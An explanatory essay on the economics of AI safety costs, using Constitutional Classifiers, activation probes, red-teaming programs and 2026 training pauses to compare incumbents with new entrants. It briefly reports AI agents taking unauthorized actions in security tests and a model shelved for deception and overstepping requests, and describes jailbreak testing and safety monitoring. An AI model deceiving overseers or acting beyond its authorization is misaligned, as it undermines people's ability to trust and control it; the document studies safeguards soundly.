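# Whether cheaper AI safety techniques widen or narrow the gap between large AI developers and new entrants

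## What safety costs a developer and how the gap is measured

AI safety techniques are methods developers use to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior the developers never intended. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, test them before release, and use other programs to monitor them once they are in use. This work takes money, computing power and staff time, and it causes delays. Researchers keep finding ways to reduce some of these burdens, but not all developers benefit equally. A large developer that already sells advanced models to many users (an incumbent) has very different revenues from a firm trying to enter or grow in the market (an entrant), so a cheaper technique can be worth a great deal to one and almost nothing to the other.

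Whether cheaper safety techniques help entrants catch up depends mostly on which cost falls and who can use the techniques. It also depends on how one measures the gap between firms, because reasonable measures give different results.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" to mean the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building and running a safe AI system instead of an otherwise equal unsafe one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) takes the idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described it in 2019 as the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values over an equivalent unaligned one.

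In principle, the tax could be anything from zero to total. If it were zero, nobody would have a reason to skip safety. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, a reference entry on an online forum about AI risk, describes the opposite extreme, where aligning the system destroys all its performance, so a developer either deploys something unaligned or gets no benefit from AI. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between. Christiano saw two ways to deal with it. Companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it, for instance by making existing algorithms easier to align. Research on cheaper safety techniques takes the second approach.

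Jensen and colleagues built the tax into a model of competing developers. Each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, and the safety it obtains is

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

Here *X<sub>s</sub>* is the computing power spent on safety, *p* is the system's performance, *A* is the productivity of safety work, and *α* governs how quickly safety improves with more computing power. The parameter *θ* represents the tax. When *θ* is large, every gain in performance increases the computing power needed for the same level of safety. When it is small or negative, the tax is small or absent, which Jensen and colleagues think likely where only safe products do well in the market. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it was both capable and safe.

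Machine-learning engineers often mean something narrower, namely the drop in a model's general test scores after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) has the formal version, in which Φ is the score on a broad set of tests:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi_{\text{before}} - \Phi_{\text{after}}$$

This figure is easy to compute but can be overinterpreted. It leaves out staff, monitoring and delay, and the evidence is mixed even on what it does measure. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that different studies capture different aspects of the trade-off, and that together they do not justify assuming an unavoidable loss of usefulness.

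Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviews earlier experiments in which training on human feedback lowered the general abilities of language models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Incumbents tend to have the largest models, so they would lose less ability than new entrants if the loss shrinks with model size.

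Canale's own measurements lean the same way for some risks. He defines the alignment burden as the effort that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. One can count it in failures found by a fixed amount of red-teaming (testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail), in the data or computing power needed to reach the target, or in capability lost along the way. He then treats the burden as a power of model size *N*:

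$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

The exponent *α* is unrelated to the one in the model of Jensen and colleagues. When *α* is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model. In public data on small text classifiers, Canale found that the computing power needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as *N* to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger would then need about four times as much defensive computing. If the training budget also grew tenfold, the defence's share of it would fall to about 40% of its previous level. In open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting expressed risky attitudes. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, his estimate was 0.89 but too uncertain to classify.

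These experiments are limited, with one training method per risk, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced systems. But they suggest that incumbents could have an advantage in safety training because their models are larger, regardless of how much they sell.

### Fixed costs and per-use costs

For comparing firms, it is most useful to separate safety costs that grow with sales from those that don't. Per-use costs grow with each query a developer's models answer, while fixed costs do not grow with use.

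Testing is largely a fixed cost. OpenAI relies on a growing suite of automated evaluations alongside slower expert reviews, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The cost of this testing rises with the number of models a firm releases, but a million extra users of the same model add little to it.

Staff costs behave similarly, and they include the features that staff would otherwise have built as well as salaries. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams after finding that its AI agents had taken unauthorized actions during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features. Researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from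 vast amounts of data, also took on safeguard and security work. An incumbent can absorb a reassignment on this scale, but many start-ups do not have 150 engineers.

The main per-use cost is computing power for safety classifiers, models that read another model's inputs or outputs and flag or block harmful ones. OpenAI uses an elaborate kind that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That figure is a peak rather than an average, because OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and a lot of computing power for checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns the real risks.

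OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a more recent figure, with monitoring using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is about 17% of the combined total, so this figure is closer to the earlier one than it looks, but the two cover different work. The 2026 system mainly monitors models during training and evaluation, when they have access to tools such as code execution. Its cost grows with the size of a developer's training runs. Much of it is a fixed cost of making a model, which does not vary with sales, and a firm that trains no models avoids it.

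Developers can also trade upfront costs for running costs, or the reverse. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. OpenAI describes this labelling as slow and costly, and a change of policy means retraining. Once trained, though, the classifier is fast and cheap to run. A reasoning classifier needs only the written policy, but it takes more time and computing power to check each item. Suppose that labelling costs $500,000 and the reasoning classifier costs an extra tenth of a cent per query. The labelled classifier becomes cheaper after 500 million queries, a number that a popular chatbot might reach quickly and a small firm might never reach. OpenAI combines the two in some areas, using small classifiers to flag content for the reasoning model to judge.

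Classifiers wrongly refuse some harmless requests, which adds a further cost that grows with use. A developer of any size that wrongly refuses one in every 200 paid requests, and does not charge for it, loses 0.5% of its revenue. It loses more if customers leave as a result. Anthropic has worked on reducing both the computing cost and the wrongful refusals of its Constitutional Classifiers.

### Delay

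Several events in 2026 showed that safety work can delay a model. In August, OpenAI slowed development of its upcoming model Astra after its evaluations could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

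Later that month OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

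Anthropic held back training rather than a finished product, which also delays the eventual release. It paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after the incidents that Axios describes. In November it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

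The same six-week delay can hurt an entrant much more than an incumbent. An entrant that expects to earn all its revenue from one new model would lose about 11.5% of a year's sales. An incumbent that expects the new model to add a fifth to its existing sales would lose about 2.3%, because customers would keep paying for the models it already has. But the firms that waited in 2026 were themselves incumbents, and others could catch up while they waited. A delay that one leading developer chooses can therefore narrow the gap, while a delay imposed on every developer, such as a compulsory testing period, probably hurts the firm with nothing else to sell.

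### Two kinds of entrant

Some entrants train their own models and face every cost described so far: safety training, tests, monitoring of training runs, classifiers and delay. Others build products, such as tutoring apps or tools for searching legal documents, on models they buy or download from someone else.

A firm that builds on a bought model does not pay separately for the model's safety training, because the supplier has already paid for it and recovers the money through the price of each query. The supplier's fixed cost therefore becomes a per-use cost for the buyer. The buyer still has to deal with the risks of its own product. OpenAI's examples are a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to screen out fake reviews. The buyer also inherits the supplier's wrongful refusals, which it often has little power to correct, and has to wait when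 the supplier holds back a model.

An entrant that trains its own models benefits directly and immediately from a cheaper way of testing new ones, but one that buys its models benefits only if the supplier passes on the saving. Both kinds of entrant can benefit from cheaper classifiers for checking user content.

### Three measures of the gap

Suppose a firm with yearly revenue *R* has a fixed safety cost *F* and a per-use safety cost that comes to a fraction *v* of its revenue. Safety then takes up this share of revenue:

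$$\text{cost share} = \frac{F}{R} + v$$

The cost-share gap is the entrant's share minus the incumbent's. If both firms face the same *F* and the same *v*, the per-use part cancels out:

$$\text{gap} = F\left(\frac{1}{R_{\text{entrant}}} - \frac{1}{R_{\text{incumbent}}}\right)$$

In an invented example, safety costs each firm $10m a year plus 5% of revenue. (If computing takes about a third of a firm's revenue, 16% of compute spending is roughly 5% of revenue, so the rate is not unrealistic.) An incumbent with revenue of $10bn spends $510m on safety, or 5.1% of revenue. An entrant with revenue of $50m spends $12.5m, or 25%. The gap is 19.9 percentage points, although the incumbent spends about forty times as much.

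If a technique halves the fixed cost for both firms, the incumbent's safety costs fall from 5.1% to 5.05% of revenue and the entrant's fall from 25% to 15%. The gap halves from 19.9 to 9.95 percentage points. If a technique halves the per-use cost instead, each firm saves 2.5% of its revenue. The incumbent then pays 2.6% and the entrant 22.5%, so the gap stays at 19.9 points.

That last change looks different if the entrant's share is divided by the incumbent's instead of subtracting one from the other. The ratio rises from 4.9 to about 8.7 when the per-use cost halves for both firms. Someone using the ratio would conclude that the entrant's relative position had become much worse, though the entrant pays less than before and trails by the same number of points. The gap in points is usually the better guide to competition, because a firm can use those points of revenue to cut its prices or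 fund research. The ratio climbs steeply whenever the incumbent's share gets close to zero, even if nothing has changed for the entrant.

Whether a new firm can enter the market at all depends on the entry threshold, the minimum resources, such as training data, that it needs to compete with the incumbent. Neither the gap nor the ratio measures this. In the invented case, the threshold can be expressed roughly as revenue. Suppose a firm can spend at most 15% of its revenue on safety and still break even. Per-use costs take 5%, which leaves 10% to cover the fixed cost of $10m, so the firm needs revenue of at least $100m. Until it reaches that level, its investors have to cover the shortfall. Halving the per-use cost for everyone lowers the required revenue to $80m. The technique therefore makes entry easier, even though it leaves the gap unchanged and raises the ratio.

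| Change | Incumbent's share | Entrant's share | Gap in points | Ratio | Break-even revenue for a new firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.1% | 25% | 19.9 | 4.9 | $100m |
| Fixed cost halves for both | 5.05% | 15% | 9.95 | 3.0 | $50m |
| Per-use cost halves for both | 2.6% | 22.5% | 19.9 | 8.7 | $80m |
| Per-use cost halves for the incumbent alone | 2.6% | 25% | 22.4 | 9.6 | $100m |
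| Per-use cost halves for any firm that spends $5m more a year | 2.65% | 25% | 22.4 | 9.4 | $100m |

Data can also make the measures diverge in the opposite direction. OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform its reasoning classifier. If customers came to expect that quality, costs might fall both for a firm that already had the examples and for a small competitor that had collected them, and the gap between the two would narrow. A newcomer without the examples would face a higher entry threshold than before.

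### Cost spreading and the adoption threshold

When the per-use cost halves for both firms, the entrant and the incumbent each save 2.5 points, which is $1.25m a year for the entrant and $250m for the incumbent. The gap does not reflect this dollar difference, but the difference strongly influences which firms look for such savings.

Economists call the underlying effect cost spreading. A bigger firm gains more from the same cost-saving idea because it can apply it to more units. The newsletter article *Big firms have different incentives* gives the example of a process that takes $1 off the cost of making each car. The process is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell ten thousand cars and $1m to a firm that expects to sell a million.

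Earlier studies had found that larger firms do more research and development but get fewer results per dollar, and many economists had concluded that size gives no advantage in research. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, showed that cost spreading can produce both findings while size remains an advantage. A large firm applies each result to more output, so it keeps funding projects after a small firm would have stopped. These later projects yield less per dollar and lower the average, but each is still worth doing.

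In the example with invented firms, a research project that costs $1m a year breaks even for the incumbent if it cuts the per-use cost by 0.01% of revenue. The entrant breaks even only if the cut is 2% of its revenue. Many small improvements to classifiers and monitoring save between 0.01% and 2%, so only the incumbent has a reason of its own to pursue them.

The argument assumes that a firm profits from a cost saving mainly by using it itself. In *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, Cohen and Klepper (1996) suppose that this is more true of process innovations, which make an existing product cheaper to produce, than of new products. Process innovations are harder to sell separately and lead to less growth, so the return on them depends more on how much the firm already produces. A cheaper safety classifier looks like a process innovation. Still, software is easier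 to license or give away than a method for running a factory, and AI firms can grow very fast. An entrant that expects to be ten times larger in two years will value a saving more by its future size than its current size. Cohen and Klepper were writing about firms in general, decades before this market existed, so it is unclear how strongly their result applies to AI safety.

Cost spreading also affects who adopts a technique that already exists. Suppose first that the incumbent develops a method that halves its per-use cost and keeps it secret. The incumbent's share falls to 2.6%, the entrant's stays at 25%, and the gap widens from 19.9 to 22.4 points. Publishing the method might seem to undo this. But a published technique still takes work to put into use: engineers have to build it into the firm's systems, test it and maintain it. Let that work cost $5m a year. A firm gains only if the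 saving of 2.5% of revenue is larger than the new fixed cost, so the revenue at which adoption starts to pay, the adoption threshold, is

$$R^{*} = \frac{\$5\text{m}}{0.025} = \$200\text{m}$$

The incumbent saves $250m by spending $5m. The entrant would have to spend $5m to save $1.25m, so it does nothing. The entrant's share stays at 25% while the incumbent's falls to 2.65%, so the gap is again about 22.4 points. In this case publication has changed almost nothing between the two firms, though any competitor with revenue above $200m would have benefited from it.

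The entrant has not lost any money at this stage, and its break-even revenue is still $100m. It is harmed if the incumbent uses its saving to cut prices. If the entrant has to match a price cut worth 2.5% of revenue, it can afford to spend only about 12.5% of revenue on safety rather than 15%, and its break-even revenue rises to roughly $133m.

Much therefore depends on how hard a technique is to implement. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of adding examples of well-behaved AI to a model's training data, counts complexity of implementation as part of the safety tax, along with lost capability, and predicts that developers will more readily adopt techniques that score low on both. If the published method in the invented case cost $500,000 a year to run instead of $5m, the adoption threshold would fall to $20m and the entrant would adopt the method. The entrant's safety costs would drop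 from 25% to 23.5% of revenue, but the gap would still grow by one point, to 20.9, because the new fixed cost would take a larger share of the smaller firm's revenue.

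## Techniques that get cheaper only inside the firm that built them

An entrant with enough revenue to pass the adoption threshold for a technique may still be able to copy only part of it, or none. How often this happens depends on appropriability, economists' term for how much of the gains from an invention its inventor can keep.

### How inventors keep their gains

The economist David Teece wrote the best-known account of the subject in 1986. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that article, begins with inventors who lost out to imitators. The British company EMI brought the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, to the United States in 1973. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth.

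How easily competitors can copy an invention depends partly on the law and partly on the technology. The recipe for Coca-Cola is easy to protect, but the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, is almost impossible to protect. Patents protect new chemicals fairly well, but competitors can "invent around" many other patents at modest cost. Teece considers patents especially weak for process innovations, which seem to include cheaper safety classifiers. Secrecy works if a firm can sell the product without revealing how it makes it. Unwritten know-how also slows imitators, because it is hard to learn without being shown by someone who has it.

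When an invention is easy to imitate, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, which are the other things needed to turn it into a product, such as factories, distribution or customer support. Some of these are generic, like most of the equipment for making running shoes, and an imitator can buy them. Others are specialized to the invention and much harder to obtain. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, treat legal and technical protection and the ownership of specialized assets as the two main drivers of an innovator's returns, and stress that they interact. A firm can publish an invention and still keep most of the gains if its competitors lack the assets to use it.

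A safety classifier should be easy to keep secret because it runs on the developer's own servers, and customers see only whether they get an answer. Anthropic nonetheless disclosed much of the method behind its Constitutional Classifiers, so they are a good test of how much of its advantage a firm keeps after that kind of disclosure.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are classifiers that block jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. They mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules for what content is permitted and forbidden. For example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping someone scale up production of restricted chemicals.

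In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model without safety training to write example conversations covering these rules. They varied the examples by paraphrasing and translating them, then trained Claude models to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. One classifier read the user's request, and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway.

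Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, about 183 of whom took an active part, and paid out $95,000. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably extracts detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. (*Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation did turn one up.) But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product.

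Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with rules about chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, while the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, blocked 14% on its own. The two overhead figures people usually quote come from this version. It used 23.7% more computing power than running Sonnet alone, and it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The version with this acceptable overhead is therefore not the one that people tested for thousands of hours.

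### How the running cost fell

The successor appeared in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four designs, including their own rebuilt version of the previous generation:

| Design | Added computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
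| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probes | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row means that the final system costs 3.5% of what the previous generation's classifiers cost, not 3.5% of the total cost of running the model. If the previous generation still added 23.7% to that total, the new one would add about 0.8%. This is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4, one of its larger models. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model, so an entrant that sells a small model should expect to pay more than 1%.

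The often-quoted 40-fold saving is measured against the exchange classifier, the most expensive design. The saving over the previous generation is about 29-fold.

The fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But its rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs also refused less than the final one, so the advance was mainly a reduction in computing.

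The exchange classifier, which came first, reads each answer together with the request that led to it, so it catches harmful answers that look harmless on their own. But it checks answers with a larger model, which raised the system's cost by half.

Cunningham and colleagues then split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier screened every exchange and passed the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. The cheap classifier could afford many false alarms because it never refused anything itself. If the stronger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the cheap one about a third of that, the average cost is

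$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The complete two-stage system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. More than half of that improvement came from moving the stronger classifier from Claude 3.5 Haiku to the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and using a more efficient software pipeline, which together cut the cost threefold. The two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of about two. Anthropic could upgrade the classifier this way because it had a better small model of its own.

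The last saving came from activation probes. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a very small classifier that reads these numbers. In its simplest form it estimates the probability of harm at token *t* as

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b)$$

Here *ψ<sub>t</sub>* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and *σ* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The guarded model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this short calculation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

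A simple probe is unreliable because a single odd token can trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training and gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. With both changes, the probe did almost as well on a stored set of jailbreak attempts as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the final system, the probe takes over the first stage and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. Because the probe uses almost no compute, average compute falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, which accounts for the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report for this step. The system blends the scores from the probe and the classifier, with a weight of 55% on the probe. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the blend is more accurate than either alone.

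Human testers spent about 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This is weak evidence that the final system is safer than the earlier designs. In that many attempts, testers would have found on average one or two vulnerabilities at the two-stage system's rate and between three and four at the previous generation's rate. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The data better support the more modest claim that the cost fell about 40-fold with no sign of weaker protection.

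### What Anthropic published and what it kept

A competitor can read about nearly all of this design. Anthropic published the architecture, the training method for the probe, the share of traffic escalated, the blending weights, the testing procedure and examples of its rules. It also shared practical lessons that firms normally keep private. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues warn that bugs in the surrounding software can make a good classifier fail, and they advise computing activations afresh during training instead of storing them.

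Some of this know-how may not transfer well even when written down. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind, where the team took the opposite approach to training and loaded all the activations once at the start because this was easier on their infrastructure. An entrant with different hardware would have to find out for itself which advice applies.

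Anthropic has not released the classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues left out some details for security reasons. Outsiders also lack the complementary assets of live traffic, small in-house models and paid testers, some of which are harder to replace than others.

Live traffic matters less than one might expect. Anthropic set the refusal thresholds for its 2026 system using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and contractors rather than users supplied the harmless examples for the first system. Anthropic used live traffic mainly to measure how often the system refused people. An entrant could set a threshold from the same public data, but it could not measure how often it refused its own customers until after launch. More realistic training data might still help, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among their ideas for improvement.

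In-house models became less important as the design improved, so the final design, which is the cheapest, is in this respect also the easiest to copy. The two-stage system needed an unreleased small model to screen all traffic. The final design needs a separate model for only about one exchange in eighteen, and a firm could train an open-weight model for this job. The design's added cost would be modest even if that model were twice as expensive to run as Claude Haiku 4.5.

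Testing costs are harder to judge. The $95,000 that Anthropic paid out in its first program would be about 0.2% of revenue for an entrant with sales of $50m, but it excludes the cost of the staff who ran the program and assessed the reports. Testing can also cost much more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent hours of computing, which would cost more than $1m at an assumed $1.50 an hour.

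Patents would probably do little to stop competitors from using the published parts. Teece's doubts about patents on processes apply strongly here. A patent holder cannot see which classifiers run on a competitor's servers, so it would struggle to detect copying. Competitors also have many ways around any particular design. Kramár and colleagues compared more than a dozen kinds of probe and found no statistically significant difference among the best three. Researchers have published on linear probes since at least 2016, which limits how much of the basic idea a later patent could cover.

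### Which entrants can copy the design

An entrant that rents a model normally gets only text from its supplier, not activations, so it cannot train a probe. It can still run separate classifiers in two stages. The table above lists 27.8 for checking without a probe and 3.5 with one, so any checking the entrant does itself takes about eight times as much compute.

A firm that uses a supplier's model benefits from the probe the supplier runs, but a probe for weapons information doesn't help with the risks of the firm's own product. Suppliers could address this by letting customers train probes on the suppliers' servers, without handing over the model's activations.

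An entrant that runs an open-weight model can read every activation. Wu and Wei (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's published probe on 20 open-weight models in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a study from the University of Washington and Anthropic. The models had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from five families, including Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. The design worked in all of them, which is good evidence that it does not depend on anything peculiar to Claude.

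Wu and Wei also found a pattern that favours firms with large models. They measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random harmful example below a random harmless one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. On a deliberately difficult task, telling true statements from false ones, the lowest error a probe could reach on the Qwen2.5 models was about

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters. Doubling the size of the model cuts the error by about 14%. With a limited number of labelled examples *D*, the error is higher:

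$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}$$

With 10,000 examples, the formula gives an error of about 0.14 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.08 for one with 72 billion. More data cannot close this gap, because the smaller model's error never falls below about 0.10. Canale's results on safety training were similar. For probes, though, the disadvantage comes from the size of the model rather than the size of the firm, and an entrant can download a large open-weight model if it can afford to run it.

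A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. In Teece's terms, the model it guards is a specialized asset. Developers have to train a new probe for each new model, so a fixed cost that recurs with every release offsets part of the per-use saving. Wu and Wei's formulas reduce this cost somewhat. Fitted to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, so a firm can estimate how many labels it needs before paying for them.

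Calibration is a harder problem for newcomers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports tests of probes on four open-weight models, using a default threshold that nobody had checked against data. The probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. On distilled models, which learn from the outputs of other models, the same probes wrongly flagged 38% to 68%. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts, so the overall refusal rate would be much lower, though probably still well above Anthropic's 0.05%. A firm whose customers ask about medicine or computer security would notice the difference.

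### How quickly others caught up

Google had a comparable system at almost the same time as Anthropic. Kramár and colleagues published results in January 2026 that informed the probes Google uses in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best combination of a probe and a language model made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although these estimates were highly uncertain. They built on earlier published research, including some from Anthropic, so their work was more a parallel development from shared ideas than a copy of Anthropic's 2026 system.

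Google also had data and expertise that most entrants lack. It trained the probes partly on traffic from one of its own products, with personal information removed, and cybersecurity experts labelled the examples of attacks. Even so, its paper could save an entrant a good deal of money. Probes trained on short prompts often fail on very long ones, and training on long prompts cost Google 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues found designs that were nearly as accurate when trained only on short prompts, with a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for training on long ones. Anyone can now use those designs without paying to test the alternatives that failed.

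Among the largest developers, Anthropic's lead in using probes lasted six months at most. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with new activation classifiers on the two more capable models, Sol and Terra. These classifiers can interrupt an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. The system card's description of these safeguards does not give their running cost.

Smaller organizations have copied parts of the system. Astroware AI and an Indian university developed an open-weight classifier that follows Anthropic's approach of generating training data from written rules. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two versions, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models. The smaller version had the best average score across seven public tests among the open classifiers compared, some of which were more than 30 times its size. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless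 prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The tests contain many borderline prompts, so the 4.3% is not comparable with Anthropic's refusal rate on live traffic.

HaloGuard came out about 18 months after Anthropic's first system and reproduces only the part that checks inputs. It does not yet check answers, and because it is a separate model, it does not reuse activations. But other researchers have shown that outsiders can build competitive probes. The probe in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and is 0.16% of the model's size. On a public test of harmful answers, it scored 82.7% on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Two specialized classifiers with about 7 billion parameters scored 84.4% and 86.7%.

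None of these outside projects has shown refusal rates as low as Anthropic's on live traffic or been through comparable human testing. But entrants can quickly copy the large saving in computing power. If running models costs a firm 30% of its revenue, the older classifiers, which add 23.7% to that cost, take 7.1% of revenue, while the newer ones, which add 0.8%, take about 0.2%. A competitor stuck with the older design would spend nearly seven percentage points more of its revenue on classifiers.

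If the newer design cost $5m a year to adopt, it would pay for itself in any firm with revenue above about $73m, which still excludes an entrant with $50m. If published designs and open models cut that cost to $500,000 a year, the threshold would fall to about $7m. The entrant would then save about $3.4m a year on computing, and further improvements that incumbents kept private could save them at most another 0.2% of revenue on this type of classifier.

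## Advantages from user data, red-teaming and accumulated experience

A published design saves a new entrant the cost of inventing a safeguard, but much of what the inventor learned from running the safeguard stays inside the firm. An incumbent has usually seen more attempts at misuse, paid more testers and fixed more failures than an entrant. If that experience lowers the cost of safety, an entrant using the same design would still pay more for the same protection.

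### The learning curve

Economists call the fall in unit cost with cumulative experience a learning curve. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found that the labor hours needed for the *N*th airframe were proportional to *N* to the power −1/3, so they fell by about 21% each time total output doubled. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, drew on this result to explain technological progress by experience. In earlier growth models, progress had just happened over time. According to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, Arrow also concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, modelled firms that compete while each moves down its own curve, and included spillovers, the knowledge that one firm produces and others use without paying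 for it.

The usual formula is

$$C(N) = C_1\,N^{-b}$$

where *C<sub>1</sub>* is the cost of the first unit, *N* is cumulative experience and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. If each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20%, *b* is about 0.32. An incumbent with 64 times the entrant's experience is six doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%, of the entrant's. The entrant pays about 3.8 times as much per unit.

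Now suppose that a quarter of the incumbent's experience spills over. The entrant has 1 unit of its own and gains 16 from the incumbent's 64, which gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{entrant}}}{C_{\text{incumbent}}} = \left(\frac{64}{1 + 16}\right)^{0.32} \approx 1.5$$

The size of the incumbent's lead in experience matters little once some of its knowledge spills over to the entrant. If the incumbent had 200 times the entrant's experience and nothing spilled over, the entrant's cost would be 5.5 times the incumbent's. If a quarter spilled over, it would be about 1.55 times, and no lead could push it above 1.57. Having several incumbents helps the entrant further. If four firms each had 64 units of experience and a quarter of every firm's experience reached all the others, the entrant's cost would be only about 1.2 times theirs.

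These numbers are close to those for memory chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, followed 32 firms through seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of output could be faulty, and experience could bring that below 10%. Costs fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of cumulative output. A manufacturer learned about 0.3 times as much from a chip made by another firm as from one it made itself, whether the other firm was domestic or foreign. Irwin and Klenow had no direct data on costs and inferred them from prices and market shares. They also could not tell whether knowledge spread through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs or engineers talking to each other.

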